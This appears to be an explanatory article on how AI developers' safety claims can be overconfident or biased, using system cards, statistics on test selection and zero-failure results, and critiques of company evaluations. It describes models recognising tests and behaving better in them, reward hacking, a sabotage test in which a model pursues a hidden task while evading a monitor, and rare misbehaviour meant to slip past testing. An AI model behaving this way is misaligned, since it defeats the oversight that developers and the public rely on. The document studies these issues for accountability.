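# Overconfidence and Motivated Reporting in AI Developers' Safety Claims

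## What a safety claim is and how it can be wrong

Companies that build advanced AI models also test them for dangerous abilities, decide whether the results permit a release, and tell the public what they found. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model, or the way the developer handles it, keeps a stated risk acceptably low. People disagree about how far to rely on these claims, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence and earns money from a reassuring conclusion.

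The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and both companies present safety as part of their reason for existing. Outsiders do some of the testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026. But the companies do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported the same month.

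### The documents

Developers make their safety claims in a few kinds of documents. One is the system card, which some companies call a model card. It is published with a model and reports the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and remaining risks. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions), mental health, hallucinations and whether the models deceive their users.

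The card applies rules from the developer's safety framework, the company's own policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must take stronger measures. Two of OpenAI's are called High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

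A risk report covers more than one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, was the company's first under the current version of its policy. It assessed all of Anthropic's models together, including those the company runs only internally, along with its security and safeguards. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months. It rated the risks in words, putting the risk from automated research and development at "very low" and the risk that its models help someone make novel chemical or biological weapons at "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

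A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The chapter consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The numbering lets a critic challenge one claim and see what else depends on it.

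### One claim taken apart

Most safety claims are shorter than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the company treats the model as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, where CB stands for chemical and biological. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains the two levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

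| Part of the claim | For Opus 5.5 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Someone uses the model to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon | The developer overlooks another route to the same harm |
| Test | Anthropic's own set of evaluations, with Mythos 5.1 as the yardstick | The testers do not draw out the model's full ability |
| Threshold | CB-2: the model can replace rare expert talent | The wording is loose, or the developer changes it |
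| Safeguard | The expanded biological safeguards already on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Users find a way round them |
| Conclusion | The model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | The developer states it more firmly than the evidence allows |

The argument is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. So the September conclusion depends on the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". The matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such caveat.

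The threshold is also imprecise. It is a description with no score attached, and Anthropic revised it in August. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his reading of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asked what result would have led the company to conclude otherwise. Some of the figures he quotes had risen steeply. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone has to weigh these results against each other, and that judgment can be wrong in several ways.

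### Mistakes, overconfidence and motive

The simplest way a safety claim can be wrong is through honest error. Anthropic published its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company removed a quotation that came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and updated its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. None of the listed corrections affected a risk rating. Over many documents, errors like these should make a developer's models look worse about as often as better.

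Overconfidence is an error in one direction, a belief in one's performance, rank or accuracy that is stronger than the evidence warrants. Moore and Healy pointed out in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using one word for these three different things.

The first is overestimation. A student who thinks he got five out of ten quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated his performance. A developer does the same when it thinks its safeguards work better than they do. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. That statement may accurately describe what the search found. But if the company concluded that no such jailbreak existed, and an outsider then found one, the company would have overestimated its safeguards.

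Moore and Healy call overrating one's rank "overplacement", as when a student believes she came top but half the class beat her. Among AI developers, only running the same test on different companies' models can expose it. Gray Swan, a startup, runs such tests, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports some of the results. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best scores. GPT-6.2 Astra did it in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two of Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A company that called itself the safest developer based on either test would be overplacing itself.

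Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, the range contains the true answer less than half the time. This error is hard to catch in verbal safety ratings because "low" specifies no range. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on unintended aims. In its August risk report, Anthropic changed its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. One revision does not prove that Anthropic was too certain in July, since careful forecasters also revise their estimates when they get new information. A long run of revisions in the same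 direction would be better evidence of overprecision.

Safety claims also need wide margins because some models recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic concedes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

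Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain this by assuming that, after a quiz, a sensible person estimates her score as a weighted average, αm + (1 − α)y. Here m is the score she expected beforehand, y is her impression of how she did, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when her impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5, but the quiz was hard and both her score and her impression are 3. If α is 0.25, she guesses 3.5, half a point too high. She knows less about the other students, so for them α might be 0.75, and she guesses that they scored 4.5. Without any vanity, she has overestimated her own score and placed herself below the class.

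Keeping a very capable model safe is surely a hard task. Moore and Healy studied people, so applying their result to companies is a guess. If it applies, ignorance alone would lead developers to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their standing against competitors. Ignorance alone would not explain why a developer overrates both.

One possible cause of a wrong safety claim is motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning biased toward the conclusion the reasoner wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. People with the second goal still look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't build one. But they search selectively without noticing, and so keep what Kunda, borrowing from earlier researchers,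 called an "illusion of objectivity". A team that wants to release its model might look for flaws in an alarming test but accept a reassuring one as it stands, and each decision would look reasonable in the meeting minutes.

Psychologists in the 1970s had objected that no motive is needed to explain such findings. People may draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more likely. This objection is also reasonable for AI developers, since a company whose earlier models caused no catastrophe has some reason to expect the same of the next one, whatever it hopes. Kunda responded by examining how goals change which memories and rules people draw on.

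She also reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned with less bias. In work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this happened only when people learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. If companies are at all like Tetlock's subjects, a developer should agree to outside review and set its thresholds before it runs the tests.

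The last possibility is strategic misreporting, which means knowingly making a slanted claim or leaving out something important in order to gain something. The person's private belief may still be accurate.

### One wrong forecast, two causes

Large construction projects are the best-studied example of how hard it is to tell sincere optimism from deliberate distortion, since both can produce the same forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 44 urban rail projects that ran 45% over budget on average and attracted half the forecast passengers. The paper offers two explanations. Under optimism bias, or delusion, planners concentrate on the details of their own plan and ignore how similar projects turned out. Under strategic misrepresentation, or deception, promoters knowingly submit a wrong figure because an honest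 one might lose them the money.

An error can even combine overconfidence and motivated reporting. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, later said that politicians had publicised a budget one-eighth the size of the real one. On his account, the true overrun was only about 100%, and the rest came from the understated budget. He was not a neutral witness, as his father had taken the blame for the overrun.

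Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the stated causes of wrong traffic forecasts in rail and road projects. Across 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were given as a main cause in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail promoters typically compete with one another for discretionary grants, while road agencies receive block funding, so a rail promoter has more to gain from a flattering forecast. The comparison does not isolate incentives completely, because planners also build more roads and so get more practice at forecasting them. The stated causes help separate the effect of incentives from that of practice, though 25% may be too low because people rarely confess to slanting a forecast.

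The authors derive a rule of thumb from cases like these. Delusion is common where people get little feedback on their forecasts, and deception is common where the forecaster's interests differ from those of the people relying on the forecast. Weather forecasters have neither problem, while the builders of one-off concert halls have both. AI developers compete for customers and capital, so their interests differ from those of the people relying on their safety claims. How much feedback they get depends on the claim. A company soon learns whether users can jailbreak its model, but it has almost no record for checking claims about a catastrophe that has never happened, so one should expect both delusion and deception in such claims.

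### Telling them apart

Private documents provide the clearest test for strategic misreporting. If a company's internal estimates are worse than its published ones, and the people who wrote the public version knew it, that is strategic misreporting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote a planner in one of the British interviews who admitted, "You will often as a planner know the real costs."

If the private and public versions agree, the speaker was probably sincere, and readers have to use the pattern of errors to distinguish honest mistakes, overconfidence and motivated reasoning. Honest mistakes overstate safety in some cases and understate it in others, and the developer corrects them when someone points them out. An overconfident developer is wrong more often than its stated confidence implies, including on questions where it has nothing to gain. Motivated reasoning produces errors that favor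 the developer. For example, the developer reruns tests that came out badly but not those that came out well, moves a threshold after seeing the score, or judges a competitor's model more harshly on the same evidence.

None of these signs is conclusive. Employees disagree, so a pessimistic internal memo may be one person's view. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some details, such as those that would help a weapon-maker, and Anthropic redacted an appendix of its February report. A gap between the private and public versions matters when the missing part would have changed the conclusion. Several people can also shape one claim, as when a researcher writes a sincere but overconfident summary and an executive who knows better cuts the caveats.

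### Which way the distortion runs

It is natural to suspect developers of playing risks down, and towards customers and regulators that is where their interest usually lies. But they can also gain by playing risks up. An investor may hear that a model is dangerous and conclude that it is powerful, and a lawmaker who hears it may pass rules that a large company can afford and a small one cannot. (In the risk factors of a share prospectus, the law itself requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong.)

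A company can honestly present the same capability as both a selling point and a hazard. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, saying it had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Yet in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers the general public only Fable, the version with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and asks organisations to apply for Mythos. Because a hazard can also be a selling point, a frightening rating doesn't prove candour. thezvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, but a more suspicious reader could take the same admission as an advertisement. An admission deserves more trust when the company gives something up as a result, such as by delaying a release or restricting sales.

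Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a product, a practice or ordinary technical progress as safer, or as more about safety, than it is. The definition doesn't require insincerity, so a company can safetywash while believing everything it publishes. People worried about the dangers of AI coined the word on internet forums in the early 2020s. They modeled it on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. Typical complaints were that a company advertised its safety team but gave it little power, or used "safety" to mean that a chatbot was polite. Researchers later borrowed the word for a study of whether safety benchmarks merely track general capability.

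## Statistical errors that make a developer's own tests look too good

A developer's errors can all favour the developer even when its staff are honest. Such errors can come from ordinary choices about which version of a model to release, how many prompts to run and how hard to push the model during a test.

### Picking the best-looking version

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, and each one gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. Not knowing this, the developer tests every version on 1,000 prompts and releases the one that fails least often.

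A typical version will fail about 20 of 1,000 tests, but the count will vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The developer has picked the luckiest of ten versions, and on average its measured failure rate will be about 1.3%. Even if every failure was counted correctly, publishing that number would understate the true rate of 2% by about a third.

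When a company estimates the value of several options and chooses the highest, its estimate for the chosen option is too favourable on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which gave the effect its name.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when a company chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is on average at least as high as the option's true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The company therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, and its error on the best one averages zero. The proof works for any pattern of random error.

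The error grows with the number of options. The middle column below uses Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces. They assume that the options have equal value and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The last column applies these figures to the example.

| Versions tested | Average error, in standard errors | Average measured failure rate of the best-looking version |
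|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |

The example is a bad case because the versions are equally good, so only luck decides between them. When the versions differ, the best one often wins on merit and the error shrinks, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated numbers after a consultant noticed they were wrong. With three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, the average error is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 they first published.

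Using the same prompts for every version also reduces the error. Easy prompts make all ten versions look better together, so choosing the best one inflates the result less. The prompts can still skew the results, but they are as likely to make the versions look worse as better.

Testing the released version on a second set of prompts from the same source removes the error. The developer chose that version partly because the first set happened to suit it. The second set didn't influence the choice, so the expected failure rate on those prompts is 2% again. This only works if the developer reports the second result whatever it turns out to be. If it retests several finalists and keeps the best score, the error returns.

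Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. They split the tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. Luck matters less when the full set of tasks is used, and in that case they estimated that top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points.

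On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented this error, since it comes from chance rather than from companies training their models on the questions. Luck made the leaders on these ability tests look more capable, and on a safety test it would make a model look less dangerous.

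### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of companies testing many versions of their own models is on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions there shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models. A company could test many versions privately and make public only the score of the one it preferred.

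The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they have no direct evidence of how much Meta gained. Instead, they entered one model twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

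LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. It said that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the gain from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to fade as new users voted.

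An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two kinds of gain from testing many versions. A company may find a version that is really better, which is part of what benchmarks are for, or it may find one that scored well only by luck, in which case the gain is an error.

The optimizer's curse depends on noise, so pointing to noise does not answer the objection. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. The intervals around the scores of the two identical copies were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high.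 That is much closer to LMArena's figure, but still enough to move a model past several rivals.

Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped the point he found most interesting, that companies could quietly withdraw low scores. In its longer response, LMArena promised a partial fix. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the site will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has received 2,000 new votes, which work as a fresh test. Readers of a system card could make a similar allowance only if the card gave the number of versions the developer had tried.

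### No failures in a thousand tests

A developer can also read too much into a perfect score. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot distinguish these possibilities.

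*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same conversion, multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. According to the paper, models with similar scores on a short benchmark can differ tenfold or more in the failures they produce at scale. The estimate also depends on what the developer counts as a failure, which might be only harmful answers or any response to a dangerous request other than a refusal.

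Choosing among versions makes the 3/n rule less reliable. A version that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 prompts with no failures. If the developer tests ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes with no failures is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A developer that releases that version and quotes 3/n is claiming more confidence than it has. To keep its 95% confidence, it would have to quote about 5.3/n, or 5,300 failures per million uses when n is 1,000.

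How much a clean result should change a reader's mind depends on how rare failures are. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works in the research arm of a security company, calculated this effect for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur used the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts. If a reader thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, and it then passes all 520 prompts, the reader should lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same perfect score lowers that chance only to 43%.

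Benchmarks of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. At the lower pair of rates, a single harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence than a clean score. Kaur also calculated that even 100,000 clean answers cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good measurements for the worst ones. But a developer that wants to rule out a very rare catastrophe needs other evidence.

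All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. A thousand prompts made from 100 scenarios, each worded ten ways, may provide little more information than 100 independent tests, for which the limit is 3%.

### When testers don't draw out a model's full ability

The result of a test for a dangerous skill depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or given it the wrong tools. The measured ability is therefore a lower bound on the model's real ability.

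Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its February risk report. In one test, the model had to rewrite low-level code to run faster. It made the code 427 times faster with a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. This was more than double its result under the company's standard setup. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work, so the standard setup alone would have put the model well below that threshold. Anthropic took the result as a sign that its tools, more than the model, had been limiting performance.

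Anthropic was less thorough in SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage. Testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on another one, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic tried several prompts but did not train the model further for this task. The company acknowledged that the model might have succeeded more often under other circumstances.

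A second test, Subversion Strategy, concerns a model that misbehaves rarely enough that no test catches it, but often enough that at least one case occurs in a large deployment. Such a model would exploit the gap that the 3/n rule describes. Anthropic judged that it had elicited Opus 4.6 too poorly on this test to have any confidence in the results.

Weak elicitation lowers capability scores, which makes a model look safer than it is. A developer in a hurry to release has little reason to spend another month improving the scaffold. Other errors can inflate the scores, for example when a model has seen the questions in training or exploits a flaw in the scoring, but these make the model look more dangerous than it is.

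### Tests that the model recognises

Better prompts and tools help when a model is trying its best, but they may not help when it recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of them, but otherwise fails at its true rate p. The developer will measure a failure rate of (1 − r)p. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and its true failure rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.2%.

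Running more tests would make the developer more confident without correcting the error. With 100,000 prompts, it would find about 200 failures and report a rate of 0.2%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, when the true rate is five times as high.

Recognition also weakens the claim a developer can make after a perfect score. If r is the share of tests the model recognizes and p is its true failure rate, a thousand tests without a failure show only that (1 − r)p is below 0.3%. With r at 0.8, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. If the developer also picked the model as the best of ten versions, that limit rises to about 2.6%, or 26,000 failures in a million uses.

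The formula is a simplification. A model might recognise the most extreme scenarios most easily, and if those are also the ones where it would misbehave, the measured rate will be lower still. A model could also behave worse in a test it recognises because it concludes that nothing real is at stake, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

Researchers agree that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In its February risk report, Anthropic called this possibility the "biggest challenge" in its tests for misaligned behaviour. Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in training or in a test about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This reasoning had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness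 to go along with misuse or harmful instructions.

These comparisons don't supply a value for r. Testers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but the model may also suspect this without writing it, so the count is better read as a minimum. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, and cites experiments in which models left out important, unflattering information. The count also doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the suspicion.

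A more informative experiment is to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 with steering vectors, which change a model's internal activity while it works. It used them to weaken the internal features that might lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the evaluations behind its conclusions both with and without steering. If a model fails more often under steering, the difference gives some idea of how much its awareness had improved the original results.

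Anthropic admitted that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic but considered the risk "adequately managed at the current level of capability", relying partly on data from real use inside and outside the company. Such data reasonably supports claims about everyday behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations because they seldom occur in ordinary use.

### Remedies and their costs

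The optimizer's curse is the easiest of these errors to fix. A developer with 1,000 prompts can use 500 to choose a version and the other 500 to measure its failure rate. That measurement is unbiased but less precise than one using all 1,000. In the earlier example, its standard error is about 0.63 percentage points instead of 0.44, and zero failures on 500 prompts rules out only failure rates above 0.6%.

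Developers who cannot spare the prompts can correct the score by calculation. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of tasks, choose the winner in each sample, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set. They adjust the average excess for sample size and subtract it from the published score. In their split-half experiment, this reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

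Such corrections can go too far. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers the same bias in randomised experiments, found in simulations that aggressive corrections made the winner look worse than it was when the options were nearly equal. When one option was clearly best, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because there was little bias to remove, and correcting the estimate and splitting the sample both added noise.

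Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand, as Moore and Healy's quiz-taker did with her score. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get those expectations from somewhere. In the example, the other nine versions are a good source to start with. They fail about 2% of the time, so the developer should suspect that a score of 1.3% is partly luck. Publishing all ten results would let readers make the same adjustment. Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, under which developers could not withdraw any score.

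Rare failures are harder to test for because the number of tests needed grows quickly as the failure rate falls. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need three million tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for predicting failures at the scale of real use from far fewer queries. But any such forecast is an extrapolation, and it can be wrong if users ask for things that the testers did not.

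Kaur instead proposes using attacks whose success rates differ more between safe and unsafe models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. But if an attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds, the tester learns nothing when it fails. Developers should therefore report how often an attack succeeds overall and how it performs on models they have reason to think are safe. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and measuring the real ones requires models whose safety the testers already know.

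Testers can address weak elicitation by trying several scaffolds, many prompts and some fine-tuning. They still can't prove that they have reached the model's limit, and users will keep building better tools after the release. A developer can allow for this by acting before a model's score reaches the threshold. In the Opus 4.6 coding test, one new scaffold more than doubled the result, which suggests that the margin may need to be large.

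Because models can recognise tests, developers need more realistic ones. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the instructions and tools that its coding product uses, based some scenarios on the company's own high-stakes work, and filtered out messages that looked artificial. Many of the scenarios based on that work came from paragraph-length descriptions rather than full records. Steering can suppress only the signs of recognition that researchers have found inside the model, and it may also change other behaviour.

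Developers can also check their testing methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the methods find it. In one exercise, Anthropic's automated audit, working without human help, found the planted behaviour in seven of ten versions of an older Claude model. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor found all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained these three models to hide what they were doing. As of February, it had also not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to escape detection.

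## From test results to a conclusion that a model is safe

Even an accurate test score doesn't show that a model is safe. Someone still has to argue from the score to what the model could do in real use, then to the harm it could cause, and finally to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Developers have often published the score and the conclusion without the argument that connects them.

### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

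A test result can't show that a model is safe if the test measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with those capabilities and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score and claim progress on safety.

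Such a benchmark may still measure something useful. A model that knows more medicine may well give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses. But readers can learn little from its score about any safety work the developer did, and nothing about risks that grow as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues wanted to define AI safety research as work on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general progress.

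Some later results do separate safety from ability. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. A benchmark that tracked only ability would have shown an improvement.

To assess risks from weapons and cyberattacks, developers rely on dangerous-capability tests, where a higher score indicates greater risk. A larger model doesn't look safer on these tests just because it is more capable. The difficulty is deciding which score is too high and explaining why.

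### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what developers do about safety. In June 2025, he argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often scored high on tests for dangerous abilities, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and that the companies then declared the models safe without explaining how the scores supported this.

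One of his examples was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. This assumes, without saying so, that a model can outscore experts on these questions and still be of little help to a novice. That may be true, since answering questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. But OpenAI didn't argue for it, or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

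Another example is Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4 did not have dangerous biological capabilities, although its stronger model, Claude Opus 4, might. The company listed many scores and thresholds but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but if Opus 4 may have dangerous capabilities, a somewhat weaker model may have them too.

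Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a standard without saying so. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one biology test could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, but didn't mention its earlier verdict. Stein-Perlman allowed that some changes of this kind might be justified, but the companies didn't explain them.

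He also thought the scores themselves were too low because of poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after counting several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was true, since its model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, but its argument was bad because the company would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

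A commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests are poor guides to real usefulness because they don't require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn as it works. This explains why a high score need not mean that a model is dangerous. It also means that once a model passes the tests, the developer no longer has its evidence of safety and needs some other kind.

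### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

By August 2025, four developers had already changed how they argued that their models were safe. They now said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards kept the risk under control. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published that month, traced the change. Anthropic made it in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in August.

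The two arguments need different evidence. To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer needs tests that would have revealed the ability if it were there. To show that safeguards are enough, it needs evidence that people who use the model through its servers can't get past its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous answers. It also needs evidence that attackers can't steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can switch the safeguards off. Both protections have to work every day, on every product, against people who learn from failed attempts, so one good test result before release can't show that the safeguards are enough.

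Stein-Perlman compared what the four companies had published:

| Developer | Evidence on misuse through its servers | Claim about theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence that it works | Protection against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals, but not against many insiders |
| OpenAI | A reasonable plan and decent evidence, though less than Anthropic | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named |
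| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Security at level SL2, as its own framework recommends |
| xAI | "Filters", with no account of what they are | Protection against any motivated attacker other than a state, with no justification |

SL2 is the second of five levels of security against theft. Stein-Perlman believed Google DeepMind's claim but thought that level was too low, because he considered SL3 appropriate for the models of the time. He found xAI's claim very implausible, partly because even Google doesn't claim to be that secure.

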